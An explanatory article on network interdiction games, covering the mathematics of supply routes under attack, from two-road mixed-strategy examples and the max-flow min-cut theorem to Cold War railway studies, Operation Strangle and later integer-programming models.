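# Logistical interdiction games: modelling supply routes under attack

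## What a supply interdiction game is

A logistical interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest over supplies. A supplier moves goods through a network of roads, railways, waterways or air routes, and an interdictor tries to stop the goods, usually by attacking some of the routes. The model specifies each side's options and the value of every combination of choices. Solving it means finding a plan for each side that the other cannot exploit. The subject belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on others' decisions, and to operations research, which applies mathematics to planning.

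An early military example, *A Game Theory Model of Convoy Routing*, condenses a 1953 paper for the Operations Evaluation Group of the US Navy Department. In its model, one player assigns ships and escorts to sea routes while the other assigns submarines. Most later work is called network interdiction, and much of it is civilian. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (Bertsimas, Nasrabadi and Orlin, 2013) lists drug enforcement, flood control and the containment of hospital infections among the field's uses. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers the field from its founding models to games in which the players have different information or move more than once.

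### The network, the budget and the payoff

Every such model starts from a network whose nodes are places, such as towns, depots and junctions, and whose arcs are the stretches of road, rail or air route between them. Supplies start from an entry point, and a delivery succeeds when they reach an exit. *Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) uses one of each. A real front has more, and *Layered Graph Security Games* (Černý, Ling and colleagues, 2024), which coined the term "logistical interdiction", uses two entry points and three exits in a test on a real road map. With several entry points and exits, the interdictor has to guess where a run begins and ends as well as its route.

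In the simplest case the supplier's plan is a path from an entry point to an exit, and the interdictor's plan is a set of arcs to attack. An interdiction budget keeps the interdictor from attacking everything. Bertsimas and colleagues express it as a plain number of arcs, which they write Γ. The more general form gives each arc e a cost C(e) and allows any set of arcs whose total cost stays within a budget B:

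Σ C(e)·y(e) ≤ B,

where y(e) is 1 if the interdictor attacks arc e and 0 if it does not. A budget of 5 would pay for a bridge that costs 3 and two stretches of open road at 1 each, but not for two bridges. How much the budget can achieve depends on the cheapest cut, a cut being a set of arcs whose removal separates every entry point from every exit. If attacked arcs stop all traffic and the interdictor can afford a cut, nothing gets through and there is no game left to play. The models are interesting when the budget falls short of that.

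The payoff is a single number that the supplier wants as high as possible and the interdictor as low as possible (or the reverse, when the payoff measures losses). Game theorists call this zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if the interdictor also cares about the resources its attacks use, or wants to use a bridge itself later. Models of this type limit those resources with a budget and leave them out of the payoff, which keeps the mathematical theory clean.

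Papers differ on which side they call the "attacker" and which the "defender", so readers need to check each paper's usage. In *Layered Graph Security Games*, the attacker delivers supplies and the defender tries to stop the delivery. This usage comes from security games, a family of models in which a defender, typically a government body, guards against an attacker engaged in something illicit. When Černý and colleagues extended these models to supply lines, they kept the attacker's label for the party trying to get through. Hohzaki and Tanaka (2017), in *Effects of a Player's Awareness of Information Acquisition and Ability to Change*, also have attackers who travel and defenders who intercept them, and in Aman, Tayyebi and Abdolahzadeh (2026), in *Dynamic maximum capacity path interdiction with asymmetric information*, the attacker also looks for a good path. Ausiello, Balzotti and colleagues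 (2026), in *Interdiction in network maximum flow and related problems*, reverse the labels, so their attacker damages the network and their defender copes with the damage. Other authors use different terms. "Evader" and "interdictor" are common where the traffic is contraband, Bertsimas and colleagues call the supplier the "flow player", and Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Contested Logistics*, call the supplier Blue and the interdictor Red.

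### Two roads and one block

In a small example game, a convoy has to get from a depot to the front, and the whole convoy must take one of two roads. It delivers 3 units if it gets through on Road A, the good road, and 1 unit if it gets through on Road B, the poor one. The interdictor can block exactly one road, and a convoy that meets the block delivers nothing. The table gives the units delivered.

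| | Interdictor blocks A | Interdictor blocks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier takes A** | 0 | 3 |
| **Supplier takes B** | 1 | 0 |

Each row and each column is a pure strategy, meaning one definite plan. A best response is the plan that does best against a given strategy of the other side. If the interdictor blocks road A, for instance, the supplier's best response is to take road B. The interdictor's best response is then to block B, which makes A the better road for the supplier, and the interdictor then does best to block A again. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because one side can always do better by switching.

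With the same roads and budget, the result therefore depends on what each side sees before it acts. If the interdictor sees which road the supplier has chosen, it blocks that road and the delivery is 0. If the supplier instead sees the block before setting out, it takes the open road. The interdictor knows this and blocks A, because blocking B would let 3 units through on A, while blocking A lets only 1 through on B. The delivery is then 1.

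If neither side sees the other's choice, each can make itself unpredictable by using a mixed strategy, a set of plans each chosen with a stated probability. Let the supplier take A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. If the interdictor blocks A, only the trips on B succeed and the average delivery is 1 − p. If it blocks B, only the trips on A succeed and the average is 3p. The interdictor will pick whichever is smaller, so the supplier wants the smaller of the two to be as large as possible. As p rises one of them grows and the other shrinks, which puts the best point where they meet:

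3p = 1 − p, so p = 1/4.

With those odds the supplier averages 3/4 of a unit whatever the interdictor does. The interdictor can choose its odds in the same way. If it blocks A with probability q, a convoy on A delivers 3(1 − q) on average and a convoy on B delivers q. These are equal at q = 3/4, so the interdictor can hold the supplier to an average of 3/4 of a unit, the same amount the supplier can guarantee.

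Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. The average payoff at equilibrium, here 3/4, is the value of the game. On average, in 9 runs out of 16 the interdictor blocks A, the convoy takes B, and 1 unit arrives. In 1 run out of 16 the interdictor blocks B, the convoy takes A, and 3 units arrive. In the other 6 the convoy meets the block and nothing arrives. The total is 12 units over 16 runs, or 3/4 per run.

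No single run delivers three quarters of a unit, so the value means most to a supplier who makes the trip repeatedly. Repeated trips are also the most practical reason for mixing. Černý and colleagues point out in *Contested Route Planning* that a fixed route becomes predictable with repeated use and easy to target, even if the planner chose it with an enemy in mind.

### Why the better road carries less traffic

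The supplier uses the good road, A, only a quarter of the time because a free run on it is worth so much that even modest traffic there gives the interdictor a reason to block it. If the supplier matched traffic to the worth of the roads, making three trips on A for every one on B, the interdictor would block A every time and the average delivery would fall to 1/4. The supplier therefore has to reduce traffic on A until blocking either road does equal damage. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* gives the general rule that in a mixed equilibrium, each player's odds make the opponent indifferent between the plans the opponent is mixing. The supplier's odds therefore need not follow its own preference between the roads.

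In general, if road A is worth a and road B is worth b, the supplier takes A with probability b/(a + b), and the value of the game is ab/(a + b). If A improves from 3 units to 9 while B stays at 1, the supplier uses A in only one run out of ten, and the value rises from 0.75 to 0.9. However good A becomes, the value never reaches 1, the worth of B. With the roads at their original 3 and 1, adding a unit of capacity to B raises the value to 1.2, while adding it to A raises the value only to 0.8, so in this game, at least, a supplier with money for road works should spend it on the worse road.

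This all assumes that both sides know the table and reason well. The same article lists common knowledge of the game and rational players among the theory's standard assumptions. An interdictor that wrongly believed the two roads were equally good would block each one half the time. A supplier who knew of the mistake should then stop mixing and send everything down A, for an average of 1.5.

### The minimax theorem, and what has to stay secret

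In the two-road game, the highest average the supplier could guarantee itself equalled the lowest average to which the interdictor could hold it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem, proved in 1928, shows that this is true of every zero-sum game in which both sides have a finite list of plans and may mix them. Each such game therefore has exactly one value, although several pairs of strategies may reach it. The theorem covers any network game in which the supplier picks a path and the interdictor picks arcs within a budget, because a finite network has finitely many sets of arcs and finitely many paths (leaving aside paths that run in circles). The answer can still be hard to find, because an interdictor that may attack any five arcs in a network of 200 has about 2.5 billion plans.

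Either side can therefore publish its odds without loss. If the interdictor announces that it blocks A three times in four, the supplier still averages 3/4 of a unit on either road. But each side must keep secret which road it has picked for the day. A supplier that knew which road was blocked would get 1 unit through instead of an average of 3/4, so secrecy is worth a quarter of a unit to the interdictor. It is worth the whole 3/4 to the supplier, who gets nothing through if the interdictor can see the convoy coming.

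The gap can be much wider. Bertsimas and colleagues construct an example, given here with round numbers. A hundred narrow roads, each able to carry one unit, lead from a depot to a junction, and two roads of unlimited capacity lead from the junction to the front. The interdictor can remove one road. If the supplier sees the removal before shipping, it can respond to the loss of a wide road by sending everything along the other, so the interdictor can do no better than remove a narrow road, and 99 units arrive. If the supplier must instead settle its shipments in advance, knowing only that the interdictor will remove one of the two wide roads with equal probability, 50 units arrive on average. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that randomising can never cut the delivery by a factor greater than the number of arcs the interdictor can remove plus one. That limit is 2 here, and the drop from 99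 units to 50 nearly reaches it.

Unlike the convoy, their supplier does not need to choose routes at random, because it ships in bulk and can divide the load between them. In the two-road example, a supplier with enough trucks to send 3 units by A and 1 by B at the same time would be sure of delivering at least 1 unit, even if the attacker knew the schedule.

The order of moves in a model is an assumption about what each side knows. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* (2009) describes the standard form, in which the interdictor first removes a limited number of arcs and the traveller then finds the shortest path through what is left. This form assumes that the traveller knows exactly which arcs have been removed. The paper itself studies the opposite extreme, in which traffic does not respond to the interdictor at all. A game in which both sides choose at the same time,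 without seeing each other's choice, lies between the two.

Some interdiction games can be played without secrecy. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) works through a case from early 1943, when a Japanese fleet had to carry an invasion force from Rabaul to Lae. The trip took three days, and the fleet could pass either north or south of the island of New Britain. It had too few escorts to divide between the two routes. American aircraft could guard one route, and would lose a day moving if the fleet took the other. On the northern route, a storm would hide the fleet for the first day. The payoff is the number of days the fleet is under attack, which the fleet wants to keep low.

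| | Aircraft guard north | Aircraft guard south |
|---|---|---|
| **Fleet goes north** | 2 | 1 |
| **Fleet goes south** | 2 | 3 |

Going north is never worse for the fleet, and the aircraft do best in the north when the fleet is there. These two pure strategies form an equilibrium with a value of 2 days, which stays the same even if either commander sees the other's move before choosing. Both sides did go north, and the Japanese lost all their troop transports and half their armed escorts.

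One battle that matched the prediction is weak support for the theory, since a fleet commander might have chosen the same route from a weather forecast alone. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, used two decisions of the Second World War to compare von Neumann's theory with US doctrine, which told commanders to choose the most promising course given what the enemy was capable of doing. What the commanders knew at the time also matters, and according to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a follow-up some three decades later, facts that came out long after Haywood wrote bear on the core of his analysis. The doctrine works well enough for the fleet, whose worst case is 2 days in the north and 3 in the south. It doesn't help on the two roads, where the enemy can reduce the value of either choice to zero and only a random draw does better.

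### What the payoff counts

Most models of supply interdiction use one of four measures. The oldest is tonnage, the amount of material that gets through, which Bertsimas and colleagues use. The second is delay. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) describes a shortest-path problem in which the interdictor tries to make the best remaining route as long as possible. The third is the probability of arrival or its complement, the probability of detection, which Washburn and Wood (1995) use in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*. The fourth is demand met, which Černý and colleagues use in *Contested Logistics* and which counts goods only up to the amount each destination needs.

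The choice of measure can change the supplier's best strategy even when the roads and the budget stay the same. Suppose the front needs only one unit, or all that matters is whether the convoy arrives. Road A, when open, is then worth no more than road B, so the supplier should take each half the time, and the convoy arrives on at least half its runs on average. If the supplier kept to the odds for tonnage, taking A on one trip in four, an interdictor that always blocked B could cut the chance of arrival to 1/4.

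## Railways as flows and the most vital link, 1955 to 1970

*Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities* (Harris and Ross, 1955) estimated how much freight the railways of the western Soviet Union and Eastern Europe could carry, both intact and with parts of the network out of action. Harris, a mathematician, and Ross, a retired general who had headed the US Army's Transportation Corps in Europe, wrote it at the RAND Corporation for the US Air Force. The memorandum remained secret until 1999, when the Pentagon released it at the request of Schrijver, who wrote *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012).

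Railway specialists of the time judged a network by its separate through lines. Harris and Ross objected that even if an air force cut every one of those lines, trains might still get through by using pieces of different lines. They wanted a model that would account for such detours and run fast enough for a commander to compare several plans of attack.

Harris and Ross's network has 44 nodes and 105 arcs. Each node is an operating division, one of the districts into which a railway company splits its daily work, rather than a town or junction. In an interview decades later, which Schrijver quotes, Harris recalled that a rail network had made little sense as a model until Ross thought of using the divisions. The capacity of an arc is the number of trains that two neighbouring divisions can exchange each way in a day. Four lines join one pair, with room for 24, 8, 2 and 10 trains, so that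 arc has a capacity of 44. Multiplying by the net load of a train (1,000 tons on Soviet main lines, 666 in Poland) converts the capacity to tons. The capacity figures are approximate, and Harris and Ross call the estimation of a single line's capacity "largely an art".

They found that if the whole network were free for westbound military traffic, the railways could deliver at most 163,000 tons a day to Poland, Czechoslovakia and Austria. A dashed line across their map marks the bottleneck, a row of arcs that this traffic fills completely. Outside the bottleneck, the traffic used about 75 per cent of capacity in Poland, Romania, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and 58 per cent in western Russia. Another bottleneck, at the river Oder, limited deliveries to Germany to 152,000 tons a day.

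Harris and Ross found the traffic pattern by "flooding", a hand method devised by their colleague A. W. Boldyreff. An assistant sends as many trains as possible out of each starting division, passes them on from one division to the next, and removes the excess wherever more trains arrive than can leave. Boldyreff said that a ten-year-old boy could learn it in a few minutes. The method can miss the best pattern, but the result can be checked. In a worked case with several divisions out of action, Harris and Ross point to four arcs, all filled to capacity, whose removal would separate the starting points from the destinations. Every train has to cross at least one of these arcs, so no other pattern can carry more.

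### Maximum flow and minimum cut

The check works in general because of a theorem that Ford and Fulkerson proved in *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, which addressed a problem Harris had given them. Traffic travels through a network from one node, the source, to another, the sink. Each arc has a capacity, and at every other node as much traffic leaves per day as arrives. The maximum flow is the most traffic that can travel from the source to the sink per day under these conditions. The capacity of a cut is the sum of the capacities of its arcs, and the minimum cut is the cut with the smallest capacity. The theorem states that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut.

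Everything that arrives must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. To show that some flow always fills some cut, Ford and Fulkerson look at the arcs that are full in every maximum flow. Suppose these arcs did not block every path from source to sink. Then there would be a path on which each arc had room to spare in at least one maximum flow. The average of those flows would deliver the same total and leave some room on every arc of the path, so the supplier could send more along it. This is impossible because the flow is already at its maximum, so the full arcs must block every path.

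Adding up the capacities of all these arcs could count the same train twice, because a path may cross several full arcs. Ford and Fulkerson therefore keep only the full arcs that traffic can reach from the source along arcs with spare capacity. These still block every path, and each shipment in a maximum flow crosses exactly one of them, so their capacities add up to the total flow.

Harris and Ross state their problem as finding the largest flow, and the solution also identifies the bottleneck. Schrijver argues that, unlike Ford and Fulkerson, they were after the minimum cut, since their memorandum opens with air attacks on an enemy's railways. He is surely right about their purpose, but their method evaluates a plan of attack that somebody else has proposed. The analyst closes the targeted divisions in the model, floods the network again, and reads off the new total flow.

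### One source and one sink for many

The theorem applies to a network with one source and one sink, but the Soviet network had several of each. Adding an artificial source and an artificial sink solves this problem. *An Interdiction Model of Highway Transportation* (Durbin, 1966) joins the artificial source to every true entry point and every true exit to the artificial sink, using arcs with zero cost and practically unlimited capacity. These arcs never fill up, so they are never part of the minimum cut, and the maximum flow between the two artificial nodes is the most that all the entry points together can send to all the exits. A lower limit on the flow from an exit to the artificial sink can represent the demand at that exit.

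The maximum flow is certain to equal the minimum cut only if any entry point may supply any exit. Ford and Fulkerson give an example in which three arcs of capacity 2 meet at a junction, and each of the three towns at the outer ends has to ship to the next. Every shipment uses two arcs, so a total capacity of 6 carries only 3 units. An interdictor must remove two arcs, with a combined capacity of 4, to stop all three shipments, so the maximum flow is smaller than the minimum cut. This matters for supply because fuel and ammunition often come from different places, and troops short of one cannot use the other instead. Harris and Ross avoided the difficulty by counting total tonnage, regardless of what the wagons carried.

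In a flow model, traffic can use every entry point and exit at once, so the interdictor no longer has to guess where a run begins and ends.

### Many trains or few

In *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, Wollmer (1963) moved from evaluating attacks to choosing a target. The supplier wants to maximise the flow, and the interdictor can destroy one arc. The best arc to attack depends on how many trains the supplier has. If trains are unlimited, it is the arc whose loss most reduces the number of trains that can pass through the system. If trains are scarce, it is the arc whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

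Distance matters in the second case because a train on a longer route makes fewer trips. If x trains a day use an arc and each needs t days to cross it and return, the arc keeps t·x trains busy. Durbin writes the limit for the whole network as

Σ t·x ≤ T,

where the sum runs over all arcs and T is the number of vehicles that the supplier has.

Suppose that two lines lead to the front. The short line takes 2 days for the round trip and can carry 10 trains a day, and the long line takes 4 days and can carry 30. With unlimited trains, 40 arrive each day, and the interdictor should cut the long line, which carries three quarters of them. A supplier with only 12 trains runs them all on the short line and gets 6 arrivals a day. Cutting the short line would halve its deliveries to 3 a day, while cutting the long line would not reduce them. The better target switches from the short line to the long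 line at 40 trains, when either cut leaves 10 arrivals a day. An interdictor that knew every line and bridge could therefore still pick the wrong target if it misjudged the number of trains.

### The most damaging strike can miss the bottleneck

Even with unlimited trains, the best single arc to destroy may not be in the minimum cut. Suppose one arc of capacity 10 feeds three parallel arcs, each of capacity 3, that lead to the front. The three parallel arcs form the minimum cut, so 9 units get through. Destroying one of them reduces the flow to 6, but destroying the feeding arc stops it entirely, although that arc is outside the minimum cut and has one unit of spare capacity.

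The largest arc is not always the best target either. If the supplier builds a second feeding arc of capacity 10 beside the first, losing either one does not reduce the flow, because the other can carry all 9 units. The best single strike is then on one of the small arcs. In general, destroying an arc reduces the maximum flow by the smallest amount that the arc carries across all maximum flows, so nothing is lost if some maximum flow does not use the arc.

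Wollmer (1964) extended the problem to the removal of n arcs, and suggested a peaceful use for it in judging how badly a road system would suffer if some of its roads closed for repairs. *Finding the n Most Vital Links in Flow Networks* gives the solution a simple form: the best n arcs to remove are the n largest arcs of one particular cut. The flow that remains is therefore

min over all cuts of (capacity of the cut − capacity of its n largest arcs).

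With n = 1 in the example, the three parallel arcs give 9 − 3 = 6 and the feeding arc, which is a cut by itself, gives 10 − 10 = 0. The formula is hard to use because a large network has an enormous number of cuts and the right one can change with n. *Determining the most vital link in a flow network* (Lubore, Ratliff and Sicilia, 1971) gives a condition that the single most vital arc must satisfy, which reduces the number of arcs to test.

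### A computer program for roads

Durbin implemented Wollmer's method in a FORTRAN IV program and applied it to roads. The program accepts up to 1,000 arcs. For each arc, the user enters the capacity, a vehicle's round-trip time, and the supplier's repair time. A repair time of zero marks an arc that the interdictor cannot destroy.

At the start of each simulated day, the program returns all repaired roads to service. It then calculates how many vehicles the supplier would need for each level of flow, up to the most the roads can carry. To choose a target, it removes the vulnerable arcs one at a time and computes the remaining flow, skipping any arc that has carried no traffic in one of these tests. It destroys the arc whose loss leaves the least flow. If several arcs tie, it chooses the one whose loss would leave the remaining flow needing the most vehicles. This tie-breaker reflects Wollmer's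 concern with long detours. The program repeats the search for each further strike until the day's allowance runs out or traffic stops.

In Durbin's example, 500 trucks supply one destination for three days, and the interdictor makes two cuts a day. The undamaged roads could carry 2,250 tons a day, but that would take 1,105 trucks. The 500 available deliver about 1,080 tons. The first cut reduces deliveries to about 810 tons a day, and the second to 720. Carrying 720 tons takes only 413 trucks, so by the end of the first day the roads limit deliveries and some trucks are idle. On the second day one road is still under repair, and two more cuts stop all traffic. By the third morning the repairs are complete and deliveries are back at 1,080 tons.

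Choosing arcs one after another is quick, but it can miss the best combination. Suppose that each unit of traffic must take one of two roads of capacity 6, and then one of three roads of capacities 7, 4 and 1. The best single strike is on the road of capacity 7, which leaves 5 units. The best second strike is then on the road of capacity 4, which leaves 1. An interdictor who planned both strikes together would destroy the two roads of capacity 6 and stop all traffic.

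### Dividing a limited effort

In Wollmer's model, each arc is either intact or gone. Mustin's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Optimal allocation of air strikes for interdiction of a transportation network* (1967), allows for partial damage. The interdictor has a limited number of sorties (flights by single aircraft) and must decide how many to send against each arc. A more general version that Mustin published with his adviser, *Optimal interdiction of a supply network* (McMasters and Mustin, 1970), replaces the limit on sorties with a total budget. It gives an algorithm for finding the plan that reduces the network's capacity the most, for a case in which the arcs have a minimum capacity.

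If attacks only partly damage an arc, the feeding arc may no longer be the best target. Suppose each unit of effort removes one unit of capacity from the arc it hits. Six units of effort would leave the feeding arc with a capacity of 4 but the three parallel arcs with only 3 between them, so the minimum cut is now the better target. If no arc's capacity can fall below 1, however, the three parallel arcs will always carry 3 units together, while the feeding arc can be reduced to 1. An interdictor with more than seven units of effort should then attack the feeding arc instead. The best plan for a large budget is therefore not always the best plan for a small one with extra effort added.

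Ghare, Montgomery and Turner (1971), in *Optimal interdiction policy for a flow network*, consider a commander whose enemy is fighting on several battlefields, and show that the problem again reduces to removing a set of arcs with limited resources. They solve it by branch and bound, a search that discards whole groups of plans once it proves that none of them beats the best plan found so far. Later work wrote such problems as integer programs.

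### What a steady flow leaves out

The model counts trains per day but ignores when they leave, so nine trains spaced evenly and nine leaving together at dusk are the same flow. The difference would matter a great deal to an interdictor looking for trains. Durbin's program adds days and repairs, but traffic within each day is still steady. The program also assumes that the supplier has perfect knowledge of the damage, since traffic shifts immediately after each strike to the best remaining pattern.

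Harris and Ross acknowledged that they had assumed capacities do not change quickly, which they thought reasonable in peacetime but not in war. They also assumed there were enough locomotives and wagons, and they did not yet have a realistic treatment of storage, terminals or short delays. They doubted that an arc has a fixed capacity at all. In one of their examples, two towns exchange 40 trains a day, 30 on a direct line and 10 through a third town. The stations at both ends can handle 40, so if the direct line is cut, railwaymen under pressure might get 15 to 18 trains a day through on the detour instead of the expected 10.

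The objective may be a bigger problem than any of these. Every model in this section has the interdictor minimise the flow that the network *can* carry, but an army suffers only if the flow falls below what it needs. If the front in the earlier example needs 1 unit a day, the interdictor can destroy two of the three parallel arcs and still leave 3 units, which is more than enough.

Operation Strangle, an Allied air campaign in Italy in the spring of 1944, suggests how wide that margin can be. It aimed to cut the supplies of the German armies in central Italy until they could no longer operate there. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, bombers had cut every through railway line to the front by 24 March, five days after the campaign's official start, and with fighter-bombers they kept the lines cut to the end, reaching an average of 75 cuts a day. A model of the through railways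 alone would have put deliveries at zero for almost seven weeks, yet the German lines held until the Allies attacked on the ground in May.

According to the same history, Allied planners estimated before the campaign that about 5 per cent of normal Italian rail traffic would cover the German forces' purely military needs. According to a wartime report in Time, based on prisoners' statements and intelligence, each of 20 German divisions was receiving 170 tons of supplies a day, which was plenty in a lull, but would have needed at least 200 in heavy fighting. Together, the divisions were receiving 3,400 tons a day and would have needed at least 4,000 in heavy fighting. Harris and Ross estimated that one single-track main line in the satellite countries outside Poland could carry 3,200 to 4,800 tons a day. This compares wartime guesses with Cold War ones, and the Germans could also use trucks,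 but it suggests that one modest railway line could carry roughly enough to supply 20 divisions.

*Operation STRANGLE (Italy, Spring 1944)*, RAND's study of the campaign (Sallagar, 1972), concluded that it had hurt German supply less than the planners expected. But it had helped the Allies in a way few had foreseen, by paralysing the German armies' movements once the ground attack began.

In *Military Movements and Supply Lines as Comparative Interdiction Targets*, a RAND memorandum that drew on Sallagar's then unpublished work, Higgins (1970) compared the transport needed to supply a division with that needed to move it. He allowed 650 tons of supplies a day for a US division in combat, which is far more than the German figure but fills little more than half of one 40-car train. Moving the same division by rail takes 70 to 80 trains. On a paved road reduced to 5 per cent of its normal capacity,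 a day's supplies would take 1.1 days to pass and the division itself more than eight. An army can also build up stocks in advance to cover an interruption in supply, but has no equivalent safeguard for troop movements. Higgins called the analysis preliminary and limited it to large regular forces, excluding the insurgencies of Southeast Asia, where small units moved on foot.

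## The interdictor strikes first and the supplier reroutes, 1993 to 2009

In most of the interdiction models that followed the railway studies, the interdictor strikes first and the supplier reroutes after seeing the damage. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, with the interdictor as leader. The interdictor chooses its strikes by working out how the supplier would respond to each possible set. Neither side needs to randomise, because the supplier already knows where the strikes fell when it chooses its routes.

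In *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993), Wood stated the problem for flows: an interdictor with limited resources chooses which arcs to attack so as to minimise the maximum flow that remains. Earlier authors had solved versions of this problem with specialised search procedures. Wood turned it into a single integer program, a problem with linear formulas and whole-number variables that general-purpose software can solve. *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem* (Royset and Wood, 2007) restates the derivation and also credits a 1991 work by Steinrauf on drug interdiction.

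### Two opposed problems become one

Let u(e) be the capacity of arc e and x(e) the flow on it. As before, C(e) is the cost of attacking the arc, B is the budget, and y(e) is 1 if the interdictor attacks the arc. If F is the total flow from source to sink, Wood's problem is

min over y of (max over x of F),

subject to

0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e)·(1 − y(e)) for every arc, and Σ C(e)·y(e) ≤ B,

with as much flow leaving each intermediate node as enters it.

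Standard software cannot solve the problem in this form, because it requires a single objective for all the variables, and here the interdictor chooses y to minimise the flow while the supplier chooses x to maximise it. Replacing the supplier's problem with its dual turns both into minimisations. Every linear maximisation problem has a dual, a minimisation problem built from the same numbers and with the same best value. The dual of the maximum flow problem is the minimum cut problem. But taking the dual directly would multiply each capacity u(e)·(1 − y(e)) by a new variable, and these products of two unknowns would make the program nonlinear.

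An intermediate step avoids the products. Royset and Wood let the supplier keep using the attacked arcs, but charge it one unit for every unit of flow that crosses one:

maximise F − Σ y(e)·x(e), with 0 ≤ x(e) ≤ u(e).

A unit that arrives over an attacked arc earns 1 and loses at least 1, so the supplier gains nothing by sending it, and the best value is the same as if the arc were gone. The interdictor's choice now affects only the supplier's objective. Taking the dual moves it into the constraints, where nothing multiplies it:

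minimise Σ u(e)·q(e)

subject to p(j) − p(i) ≤ q(e) + y(e) for every arc e from node i to node j,

Σ C(e)·y(e) ≤ B,

where p is 0 at the source and 1 at the sink, and every variable is 0 or 1. The supplier's maximisation has disappeared, and one minimisation chooses everything.

The new variables describe a cut. The label p(i) is 0 if node i lies on the source's side and 1 if it lies on the sink's side. When an arc crosses from the source's side to the sink's, the left-hand side of its constraint is 1, so either q(e) or y(e) must be 1. Either the arc's capacity counts toward the total or the interdictor spends budget on attacking it.

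Suppose the arc of capacity 10 is now a bridge to a junction where three roads begin, each of capacity 3. Attacking the bridge costs 3, attacking a road costs 1, and the budget is 2. If the junction is on the sink's side, only the bridge crosses the cut. Attacking it would exceed the budget, so the total is 10. If the junction is on the source's side, the three roads cross the cut. The interdictor can attack two of them, which leaves a total of 3. The program minimizes the total, so 3 units get through. When every arc costs the same to attack, the total is the capacity of a cut minus that of its n largest arcs, which is the formula from *Finding the n Most Vital Links in Flow Networks*.

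### What makes the problem hard

To stop all traffic with the fewest resources, an interdictor can replace each arc's capacity with the resources needed to attack it and compute the minimum cut, which is easy. The problem is harder when the budget is too small to stop all traffic. For any one cut, the interdictor must find the set of arcs with the most total capacity that can be attacked within the budget, which is manageable when the resources needed for each arc are small whole numbers. But a large network has far too many cuts to try them all.

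Wood proved that the problem is NP-hard. A single maximum flow calculation quickly gives the effect of a given set of strikes, but no known method is guaranteed to find the best set in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Such a method would also lead to similarly fast methods for many scheduling, packing and routing problems for which none is known. Wood's result shows that the problem is NP-hard in the strong sense, which means it stays hard even when the numbers in the data are small. Royset and Wood point out that it also stays hard when every arc takes one unit of resource to attack.

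The problem's difficulty also depends on the shape of the network. A network is planar if it can be drawn on a flat sheet with arcs meeting only at nodes, which is true of many road maps apart from their flyovers and tunnels. Bertsimas and colleagues note that Wollmer's 1964 algorithm solves the equal-cost problem quickly on planar networks. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026) report in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* that the problem with unequal costs is hard even on planar networks, but only in the weak sense, meaning that the difficulty comes from large numbers in the input.

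NP-hardness concerns the worst case as networks grow, so it does not prevent an analyst from solving a particular network. Royset and Wood speed up the search by introducing a value λ, the flow that one unit of budget must remove to be worth using. Each arc in a cut then counts as the smaller of u(e) and λ·C(e), since the interdictor either leaves the arc alone or uses budget to attack it. Finding the smallest cut with these values is an ordinary minimum cut problem, and subtracting λB from the result gives a lower bound on the remaining flow. In the example, with λ = 3, the bridge counts as 9 and the roads as 3 each. Both cuts total 9, so the bound is 9 − 3·2 = 3, which is the exact answer.

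The bound can also be poor. If the bridge were the only link to the front, a budget of 2 could not destroy it and 10 units would get through, but the best bound at any price is 3⅓, because the method assumes that spending two thirds of the cost of destroying the bridge removes two thirds of its capacity. Royset and Wood close such gaps with a search that skips any cut whose bound is no better than the best plan found so far. The search ran 10 to 100 times faster than a version that left this step to a standard integer-programming solver. Repeating the calculation at different prices shows how the remaining flow falls as the budget grows, which helps a commander who does not yet know how many aircraft will be available.

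### Delay instead of tonnage

Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, treat a supplier that cares about time. Attacking arc e, which normally takes c(e) to cross, adds a delay of d(e). The interdictor wants to make the supplier's quickest route as slow as possible. The dual is even simpler here, because the delays enter the length of a route directly. Yeh (2026), in *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, writes the resulting program as follows, with the symbols changed here to match the flow problem:

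maximise π(sink)

subject to π(j) − π(i) ≤ c(e) + d(e)·y(e) for every arc e from i to j,

Σ C(e)·y(e) ≤ B, and π(source) = 0.

The number π(i) acts as an arrival time at node i. The constraints prevent π(i) from exceeding the travel time to i by any route, so the largest possible π(sink) is the travel time by the quickest route to the sink.

Suppose a supplier drives along a shared stretch to a junction and then takes road A or road B to the front. The whole trip takes 40 minutes by A and 50 by B. A strike on A or B adds 30 minutes to that road, and a strike on the shared stretch adds 15 to both routes. With one strike, the interdictor should hit the shared stretch, which makes the quickest trip 55 minutes. If the interdictor hit A instead, the supplier would take B and arrive in 50 minutes.

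Israeli and Wood solve the program by decomposition, which adds the supplier's routes only as they are needed. If the interdictor considers only route A at first, its best strike is on A, and it expects a trip of 70 minutes. The supplier's best reply is B, at 50 minutes, so the analyst adds B to the list. Against both routes, the best strike is on the shared stretch, and the expected trip is 55 minutes. The supplier's best reply also takes 55 minutes, so the search ends. A large network has vast numbers of routes, but the list often needs only a few. Israeli and Wood's refined versions of this method were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole program directly.

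### Why a ranked list of targets fails

Ranking arcs by importance and protecting them from the top down can fail when planners do not know how many strikes to expect, because the best pair of targets may not include the best single target. In *Network Interdiction* (2022), Billingham and Martinez, two analysts at MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, show this with a small network that can carry at most 20 units from node A to node F. The best single strike, on arc A–D, cuts the maximum flow to 5 units. With two strikes, the interdictor can stop all traffic, but only by hitting D–F together with either D–E or E–F.

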